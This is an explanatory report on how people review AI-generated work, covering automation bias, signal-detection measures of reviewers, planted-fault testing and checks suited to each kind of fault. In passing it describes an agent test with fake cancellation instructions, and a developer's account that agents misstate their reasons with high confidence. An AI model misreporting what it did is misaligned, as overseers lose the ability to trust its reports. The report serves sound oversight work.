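# Checking AI output in knowledge work: how people catch faults and how to organise the teams that do it

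## What checking a machine's work involves

In human review of AI output, a person called the *reviewer* examines what an AI system has written, decided or done before anyone relies on it. For example, a lawyer reads contract clauses that a language model drafted, or an engineer reads code that an AI system wrote. The reviewer looks for *faults*, which are errors in what the AI system produced or did, whether or not anyone notices them.

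Some of the current interest in checking AI output comes from law. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) observe in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Effective oversight in this sense reliably reduces the risk, so a signature alone does not qualify. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for their systems' decisions.

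### From producing to checking

Even before AI, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found that people had to check the machine's work wherever automation took over something they used to do by hand. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) collects several cases. When cockpits gained automatic detection of nearby aircraft, pilots' work shifted to supervising the new equipment rather than decreasing, and pilots reported spending time on understanding it that they would otherwise have spent on flying. Stock traders who went from making trades to monitoring them could not follow events in real time, so they monitored in less detail and missed more.

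Simkute and colleagues see the same "production-to-evaluation shift" among people who use generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images on request. Programmers working with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as one types, compared the job to proofreading. One complained of not spotting errors at once, and of understanding the generated code less well than code written by hand. That complaint goes some way to explaining why checking is a different task from writing and not just a shorter one. A person who writes a paragraph knows why each sentence is there. A reviewer gets the sentences without the reasons and has to rebuild them or do without. (Current systems will supply reasons on request, but those are more output to check.)

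Software shows how far the shift can go. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they go in) that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review bots did much of the reviewing that people no longer did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues caution that the measure misses many defects.

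An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools and with little direction in between. Its reviewer has to check a series of actions rather than a document. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) ran an agent overnight on a scripted stream of messages that included refund demands and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent made no refunds and no wrong cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line. If it had cancelled an order, a reviewer reading the log in the morning would have found the fault only after it took effect.

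It is less clear how far office work in general has shifted towards checking, since one software company with unlimited tool budgets doesn't represent the whole economy. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments that people's work should shift towards specifying, verifying and overseeing, but they find little sign of that shift in labour-market data. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks. Still, an office that lets a system draft its decisions has made the shift, whether or not the average office has.

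### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why checking a machine's work is harder than it looks, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that tends to include the hardest ones. In practice, operators watch that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

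Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Manual skill fades with disuse. People develop knowledge of the process only through use and feedback, and they recall it readily only if they use it often. The operator also lacks the current picture of the plant that comes from controlling it by hand. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture. Something has probably gone wrong by the time anyone needs to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

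Bainbridge thought watching was worse, although it sounds easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*. The company also installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, so it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should judge or overrule its decisions. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only check whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

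This carries over partly to an office. A drafted letter, unlike a reactor, can wait while the reviewer opens the file. Many faults are also much easier to confirm than the draft was to write. Comparing a policy number with the record, for example, takes seconds. Her argument is strongest where reviewers have only their own judgement to check against, or where the volume leaves time only to ask whether the draft reads well. She also observed that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Fluent AI drafts often don't fail obviously. A *silent fault* is one that sets off no warning, failed test or visible oddity, such as a well-written decision letter that applies last year's deductible.

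### The vocabulary of missed faults

In a hypothetical insurance office, an AI system drafts 1,000 claim decisions a day, and reviewers check them before they go out.

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the office's system normally flags any draft with missing documents, but it fails to flag a claim that lacks a repair estimate, and the reviewer approves the claim because there is no warning. A *commission error* is following wrong machine advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a draft refuses a claim because the policy had supposedly lapsed, and the reviewer signs the refusal even though the payment record in the same file shows that the premium arrived on time.

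Such mistakes often come from habits. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. For example, after a month of mostly sound drafts, a reviewer who used to open every claim file opens one in ten. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. A reviewer with this habit may open every file, but reads the system's payout figure first and never works one out independently.

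*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts and novices both show these habits. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The effects can be large. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, described in Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aided group's response rate was far lower than that of the volunteers who had only their instruments.

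But a missed fault does not prove that the reviewer had either habit, because people can open the file, consider everything in it and still not see what is wrong.

Two checkers, human or AI, have *correlated misses* if they tend to miss the same faults. A human and an AI show *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. *Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any idle or unchecked.

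### One day's drafts in numbers

Suppose that 5% of the office's 1,000 drafts contain a fault before any review. This share is the *fault rate*, and it means that 50 drafts are faulty and 950 are sound. Suppose also that the reviewer flags 60% of the faulty drafts (the *catch rate*) and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. Each wrong flag is a *false alarm*. Every draft then has one of four outcomes.

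| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty draft | 30 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound draft | 38 (false alarms) | 912 (correct rejections) | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 932 drafts that go out, 20 are faulty, or about 2.1%. Review has cut the share of faulty work by more than half. The reviewer wrongly flags just one sound draft in 25, but there are 19 sound drafts for every faulty one, so only 30 of the 68 flags are right. A colleague who handles the flags will see mostly sound work and may unfairly conclude that the reviewer is careless.

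Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This reviewer judges 942 of 1,000 drafts correctly, or 94.2%, but somebody who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 95%. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because a person who flags everything catches every fault. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a memory test that contains only faces the person has already seen, so someone with total amnesia who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score. A test of reviewers therefore has to include sound work as well as faulty work, and count both missed faults and false alarms.

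Real reviewers can do worse than the invented one. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with a degree and teaching experience scored how far they agreed with each of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings were *planted faults*, errors that someone adds on purpose to measure or maintain the catch rate. For a randomly chosen planted fault and sound rating, the reviewers agreed less with the planted fault about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the invented reviewer would reach about 92%.

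### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, explains how the two rates hang together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, lay out the method. Imagine that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faulty drafts look fine and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer flags a draft whenever suspicion passes a threshold, which is the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty drafts and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all. The formula is

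d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with z(0.50) = 0. For the insurance office, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so d' is about 2.0. For the raters in the teaching-video study, the 77% corresponds to a d' of about 1.0.

The measure c gives the position of the criterion and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A c of zero means the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting drafts through. For the office's reviewer, c is 0.75.

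If a manager tells this reviewer to be stricter, the criterion changes but d' stays at 2.0, because the reviewer has learned nothing new about claims.

| Criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty drafts flagged, of 50 | Sound drafts flagged, of 950 | Faulty share of what goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (more lenient) | 37% | 1% | 19 | 10 | 3.2% |
| 0.75 (the office's reviewer) | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 2.1% |
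| 0.28 | 76% | 10% | 38 | 95 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 42 | 152 | 1.0% |
| −1.0 (very strict) | 98% | 50% | 49 | 475 | 0.2% |

Every row describes the same skill. Moving from 0.75 to 0.28 catches eight more faults and costs 57 more false alarms, about seven for each extra fault. The next step down costs about 14 for each. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would think the reviewer had improved. To catch more faults without more false alarms, the office has to reduce the overlap between how faulty and sound drafts look to the reviewer, which means raising d'. (The words can confuse: psychologists call the suspicious end of this scale "liberal", because the person says "yes, a fault" more freely. "Strict" here means quick to flag, as it does for Peh and colleagues.)

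The best criterion depends on how rare faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule, which in simplified form is to flag a draft when its appearance is more than (sound drafts ÷ faulty drafts) × (harm from a false alarm ÷ harm from a miss) times as likely to come from a faulty draft as from a sound one. With 19 sound drafts to each faulty one, the balanced row, c = 0, is best if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The office's actual reviewer behaves as if a miss did only about four times as much. That reviewer is probably too lenient if a wrongly refused claim leads to a complaint or a lawsuit, while a false alarm takes up five minutes of a colleague's time.

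Professionals have mistaken differences in criterion for differences in skill. In 1949 radiologists were disturbed to learn that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that nobody could explain the disagreement until it emerged that the radiologists' different criteria were partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold for suspicion and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

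d' assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of draft, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test this. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. If the spreads differ, d' will change when the criterion moves, even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. In a small test, a reviewer may also catch all five faults, which gives a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number of faults caught and one to the total number of faults, and adjusts the false alarm rate in the same way.

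### Who takes part in the studies

Catch rates have been measured in very different groups of people, and a rate from one group may not hold for another. Much of the older work put students in simulators, where researchers control every failure, but students lack a professional's knowledge and have no job at stake. Online experiments recruit crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a website. This makes large samples affordable, but many crowd workers earn more by finishing sooner, so their catch rates may understate what an accountable employee would manage. Professionals know the subject, but they are expensive, samples are often small, and "expert" can mean no more than the degree and teaching experience of the 12 raters in the teaching-video study. Researchers may also stop professionals from working as they normally would. In a comparison with an AI system described by Margondai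 and colleagues, 21 physicians averaged 20% on very hard diagnostic cases, without search engines or colleagues to consult. Company records such as those of He and colleagues cover real work on a large scale, but nobody knows how many faults the work contained, so a catch rate can't be calculated from them. Pooling the experiments does not remove these differences. The largest synthesis of human–AI experiments that Margondai and colleagues discuss covers 106 of them, mostly from before today's language models and often with simple classifiers, and their results vary enormously.

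## Measuring how many faults reviewers catch

The invented insurance office's records show that its reviewer flags 68 drafts a day, but not that 20 faulty ones get through, because a draft with a missed fault looks the same in the records as a sound one. A few will come back as complaints, but a claimant who gets a well-written refusal may just accept it. The office therefore can't calculate the catch rate even from a complete log of the reviewer's decisions. Somebody has to know which drafts were faulty without relying on the reviewer, either by thoroughly re-checking a sample or by planting the faults. It makes sense to do this before changing the review process, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the change helped.

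### The Greek teachers

In one of the largest recent experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise that had already been marked. The mark was always 5 out of 10, and it was always wrong. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version only one was, so it deserved a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grading system had. A computer assigned both the version and the label at random. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

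The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points off, and one who corrected it fully would be 0 off. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points under a colleague's label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county raises the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.5), which gives the paper's main figure of a 22% larger gap under the AI label. Randomisation should already have made the groups similar, so 22% is perhaps best read as the higher of two reasonable estimates.

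For lenient marks, the gap was about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label. This difference is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues do report a significant difference between the two versions when they analyse them together.

Teachers still ended up 1.4 points off on average when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, even though the list made the right answer almost obvious. That gap matters more than the effect of the label. Some teachers may not have seen it as an error. In their comments, teachers wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when grading. But for managers, the study is more than a warning about AI, because part of a wrong mark survived review whoever teachers thought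 had given it.

Because each teacher saw only one exercise, the experiment cannot measure any individual's catch rate or show what happens as a reviewer gets used to a system. It also included no correct marks, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The AI label may have made teachers worse at seeing the error or just less willing to overrule it. The second seems more likely, given the list, but the data cannot show which is true. No real student's grade depended on the answer.

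The evidence for the researchers' explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. After grading, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intent, and how well they understood its reasoning. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate cause, attributed about 73% of the effect for harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. The researchers randomised the label but could not randomise the teachers' opinions, and teachers who had just let a harsh mark stand may have rated the grader as competent to justify their decision. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label raised perceived ability. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation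 evidence suggestive.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the experiment's result, because the half of the experiment with lenient marks found no such preference. The university also stresses that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper presents this finding more cautiously, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by age.

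### Doctors, managers and other professionals

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from summer 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. On the top-choice diagnosis, they scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

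None of these numbers measures how many errors the doctors caught. The top-choice score is a share of the available points, according to the trial's entry on MedPath, a directory of clinical trials. The averages also appear to include the three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it would be about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors probably never saw the errors they were supposed to catch.

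The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret too. A doctor who spotted a planted error and discarded the advice still had to find the diagnosis alone, while a doctor in the other group had the right answer on the screen. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice. A third group without AI would have helped separate these two effects. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Both groups saw the errors, but the group that also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be scored 7.6 points higher. This is evidence about the effect of the cues, but it doesn't show how much the errors lowered scores.

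An experiment by researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG is closer to office work. It is listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a study of HR and finance professionals. Managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents, all containing errors, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). Some managers read that an AI employee had done the work, some that an AI tool had, and some that a human had. The website The State of Brand describes two of the errors. One was a claim in a budget document that a contract would reduce costs, when the attached spreadsheet showed expenses going up. The other was an advertisement for an entry-level job that required more than ten years of experience.

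BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. According to The Star, however, the label made little difference overall, and the drop occurred among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, so the 18% most likely describes that subgroup. The figure is also relative, so it could mean a drop from 50% to 41% of errors caught, or from 90% to 74%.

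The study of teaching-video ratings is more useful for estimating an actual catch rate. Dong and colleagues warned their 12 raters that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that anyone had altered its scores. If we count an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a flag, the raters caught 44% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ratings. That puts their criterion (c) at about 0.7, so they were about as lenient as the insurance office's reviewer. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. The difference is in the same direction as the Greek result, but with only 26 planted faults it could easily be due to chance.

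Experience helps reviewers catch faults, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

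| Reviewers | Share of AI output that was faulty | Result with faulty output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,339 Greek teachers | All (one mark each) | 1.6 points off the fair mark if harsh, 1.8 if lenient | Same marks from a "colleague": 1.4 and 1.9 |
| 44 doctors in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | 73% reasoning score | Error-free advice: 85% |
| Over 1,200 HR and finance managers | All five documents | 18% fewer errors found, probably in a subgroup | Same documents under a different label |
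| 12 raters of teaching videos | 34 of 120 ratings, 26 of them usable | 44% caught | 10% false alarms on sound ratings |
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | 20% to 46% rated correctly | About 80% with correct suggestions |

People can do much better when they are proofreading. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test in which researchers seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89% of these errors, and the other doctors found 80%. Because results range from 20% to 89%, no published figure can replace an office's own measurement. Faults were also far more common in these experiments than in most offices, and people search differently when faults are rare.

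### Planting faults in the office's own work

The insurance office can measure its own catch rate by taking drafts it believes are sound, adding one fault to each, and putting them in the ordinary queue. The faults have to resemble those the AI system really makes. Past complaints and corrections provide examples, but only of faults that somebody eventually noticed. The office can find others by running old claims through the system and checking the drafts slowly against the files. Similarly, Goulas and colleagues wrote their grading scenarios with a small panel that included three educators, then compared the errors with ones that ChatGPT-4o made on grading tasks.

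A test that plants only wrong names and figures, which are easy to write, doesn't measure whether reviewers notice missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. The test involved no human reviewers, but people probably also find a missing paragraph harder to notice than a wrong one. The insurance office could test for this by planting some refusals that leave out the claimant's right to appeal.

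The measured catch rate can depend heavily on the mix of faults in the test. Dong and colleagues' raters caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Suppose the insurance reviewer catches 90% of wrong policy numbers and 30% of overlooked exclusions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. But if four in five real faults are overlooked exclusions, the reviewer catches only 42% of real faults. So the office should report the catch rate for each kind of fault, and weight those rates by its best estimate of how common each kind is in real drafts.

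A second expert should check every planted fault before it is used. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a junior radiologist inserted errors into 100 of 120 reports, and board-certified colleagues then decided together which errors to keep. This check is worthwhile because some planted faults turn out to be unusable. Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings and had to discard 8 as invalid. The radiology reports with inserted errors contained two to seven each. For office drafts, one fault each is more suitable because it is closer to ordinary work, and a reviewer who finds one error will look harder for the next.

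Planted drafts should look like all the others and arrive at random times, and the reviewer should not be able to see who last edited the file. The number of planted drafts also matters, because too many would noticeably change the reviewer's job. Ten a day would add a fifth to the office's 50 natural faults a day, but if the natural fault rate were 1%, they would double the number of faults.

The office should decide in advance what counts as a catch. If a reviewer sends back a draft because of its tone and never mentions the planted wrong deductible, the reviewer has stopped the fault without finding it. It is best to record faults stopped this way separately from faults found. A supposedly sound draft may also contain a fault that nobody planted, so somebody has to check each flag before counting it as a false alarm. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the test cannot show whether the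 system that caught the most errors also raised the most unfounded objections.

Finally, a planted fault must never reach a claimant. The safest method is to have the software that sends letters block every draft on a list of planted ones, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone other than the reviewer maintains the list and confirms at the end of each day that every planted draft has been removed. The original draft, without the planted fault, then goes to a different reviewer, since nobody has checked it yet. If the office uses reviewers' corrections to improve the AI system, it must keep the planted drafts out of that data. Using copies of closed claims avoids most of the danger, provided the dates don't show reviewers that the claims are old.

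### How many faults a test needs

Suppose that the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted faults. The catch rate is 60%, but another 50 faults would give a somewhat different number. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the catch rate and n is the number of faults. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many faults. The last two columns of the table show how many outputs the office would have to go through to find that many natural faults.

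| Faults in the test | Margin around 60% | Outputs needed at a 5% fault rate | Outputs needed at a 1% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 370 | ±5 points | 7,400 | 37,000 |

Collecting this many natural faults takes a lot of checking. At a fault rate of 1%, someone would have to check about 37,000 outputs, carefully enough to miss almost nothing, to find 370 faults. By planting ten faults a day, the insurance office could have 370 in 37 working days.

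Small tests can make reviewers look better than they are. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 55% will catch five faults out of five about one time in twenty. Comparing two catch rates takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, the office needs about 350 planted faults before the change and another 350 after it. A whole department can manage that, but one person who meets a planted fault once a day would need years. Individual scores can therefore identify someone who misses nearly everything, but they can't rank colleagues who differ by a few percentage points.

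The formula assumes that each judgement is a separate test. Dong and colleagues had 312 judgements of planted faults, but these came from 12 people looking at the same 26 faults. If one fault happened to be very hard, it lowered all 12 scores. Likewise, an office that shows the same ten faults to 37 reviewers has 370 judgements but has learned about only ten faults.

Re-checking drafts that the reviewer passed is still a worthwhile supplement because it finds real faults. It is slow, though, because so few of those drafts are faulty. A careful check of 200 would find about four.

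### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations already record how often reviewers change or reject what the AI proposes, and they can use this *override rate* as a sign of whether review works. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may point to rubber-stamping where some disagreement is to be expected, but notes that a low rate could also mean the AI is very accurate.

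That concession is a serious problem for the measure. The override rate depends on three unknowns:

override rate = fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate

An override rate of 1%, or ten drafts a day in the insurance office, fits all of the following situations.

| Fault rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overrides per 1,000 drafts | Faulty drafts that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
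| 1% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 10 | 45 |

The override log would look the same for all three reviewers, so a 5% threshold would flag the excellent reviewer in the top row along with the other two. A high override rate is no more reassuring, because a reviewer who rewrites sound drafts as a matter of taste will also have one.

How often reviewers override an AI can reveal little about how many faults they notice. In Dong and colleagues' study, raters changed their own scores in 17% of cases when the AI's rating was right and in 21% when it was a planted fault. These revisions suggest that the raters could hardly tell the two apart, but their agreement ratings show that they often could. The revision rates were probably so close because the raters had scored each video before seeing the AI's rating, and someone with a good score has no reason to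 change it when the AI's is bad.

ThinkTech recommends comparing the override rate with a baseline from the first weeks of use, when reviewers were presumably more alert. This is better than using a fixed threshold, but the rate may also have fallen because the AI system improved. A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to run a test with planted faults, but it can't replace that test.

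### When reviewers know about the test

One objection to these measurements is that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. ThinkTech raises this objection and considers blind checks more reliable but harder to carry out. If the insurance office announces a test for the second week of March, the results will show how well its staff review claims that week, but not necessarily at other times. The published experiments have a similar problem, because their participants knew they were in a study, and Dong and colleagues explicitly told their raters to verify.

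Airports have dealt with the objection by testing screeners continuously, using a technique called *threat image projection* that has been in use for more than two decades. While a screener watches the X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into one of them. The screener responds as if it were real. The software then displays a message that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. Screeners know that the software is running but not which bags will contain an artificial threat. Real bombs are so rare that without artificial ones an airport would have almost no way of knowing its catch rate.

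The same approach would suit an office. If reviewers know that any draft may contain a planted fault, they work under the same conditions every day, and the measured catch rate describes their ordinary work for as long as the planting continues. The planting may well raise the catch rate, which would also mean better review. Planting faults in secret would show more accurately how reviewers work when they don't expect them, but probably only once, because staff will talk as soon as somebody finds one. They may also reasonably resent being tested in secret, especially if the first result appears in a performance review.

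When faults are planted continuously, reviewers may learn to spot the planted ones but not the real ones. A screener may recognise a stored image of a pistol after seeing it several times. A claims reviewer may notice that planted faults are always in the payout figure, or that the altered sentence doesn't sound like the rest of the letter. To reduce this, the office can retire faults after a few uses and have several people write them. It can also use several months of re-checked drafts to estimate the catch rate for natural faults, and compare it with the rate for planted faults of the same kind. If reviewers catch 80% of planted wrong deductibles but only about half of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy to recognise, and the lower rate is the better guide to how many wrong deductibles reach claimants.

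## Matching the check to the kind of fault

A low catch rate shows that reviewers are missing faults, but not what they should do differently, which depends on what they look at. A reviewer who reads a refusal letter carefully will find a garbled sentence but not last year's deductible, because the letter reads equally well with either figure. To catch the wrong deductible, the reviewer has to look at something that distinguishes it from the right one, such as the policy record. In signal detection terms, checking the policy record raises d', the reviewer's ability to tell these faulty drafts from sound ones, and rereading the letter does not.

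### What exposes each fault

| Kind of fault | Example from the insurance office | What exposes it | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | The letter has a blank where the payout should be | The draft itself, or a failed automatic test | Almost nothing |
| Invented reference | The letter cites a policy clause that does not exist | Looking up the clause | Seconds, and software can do it |
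| Wrong figure | The payout uses last year's deductible | The policy record, or a fresh calculation | Seconds to several minutes |
| Omission | The letter ignores one of two damaged rooms | A list of what the letter should cover, made from the claim file | Reading the whole file |
| Breach of an unstated requirement | A refusal follows the policy's wording, but the office has always paid such claims | Somebody who knows how the office treats these claims | An experienced colleague's time |
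| Wrong action by an agent | An AI agent pays the same claim twice | The bank record | Minutes, plus the cost of undoing the action |

A visible failure takes little effort to find because it interrupts the work. But passing an automatic test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test rules out only the faults its writer thought of.

Checking a reference can mean several things, each taking much more effort or money than the last. Hicks (2026) describes these checks for lawyers in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A free lookup shows whether a cited case exists. Finding out whether a later court overturned it takes a citator, a service that tracks the later history of cases, usually for a fee. To tell whether the case supports the point it is cited for, someone has to read it carefully. Even if every citation is perfect, an AI-written brief may give away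 an argument that the client could have won, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will see the problem.

Omissions are hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to look at. For content that every letter needs, such as the right to appeal, a standard checklist is enough. Checking for facts particular to one claim involves a large part of the work of writing the letter, because the reviewer has to read the file and decide what the letter should mention, preferably before seeing the draft.

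An unstated requirement is one that colleagues take for granted. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), experienced software developers said that they consider security, performance and ease of maintenance without being asked, but that AI agents overlook constraints nobody has spelled out. Once somebody writes such a requirement down, violations are easier to find, so an office can gradually add some of these requirements to a checklist.

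An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. One developer in the same interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, but still very confident. The reviewer should look at whatever the agent acted on, such as the bank account or the mailbox. Even a perfect check of the bank record comes after the money has gone, so some developers list in advance the things an agent may never delete.

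### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent faults

People often check a great deal without producing the evidence that would expose the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded this in detail in a study of 36 people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, who were asked to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. Before participants could finish a task, their code had to pass automatic tests whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

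The researchers controlled the code that the agent first produced for each participant's six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it contained a fault that made the tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent fault, which violated a less obvious requirement but did not make the tests fail.

Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, which they had to do to continue. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a usable result. They recognised a few more but did not fix them, so they noticed about 45% in total. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where the fault remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when the fault remained as when they had fixed it.

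More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, with six beginners fixing two faults out of 12 and seven advanced programmers fixing eight out of 14, so the trend is more believable than the exact percentages. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. On this evidence, organisations should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than how much they use AI.

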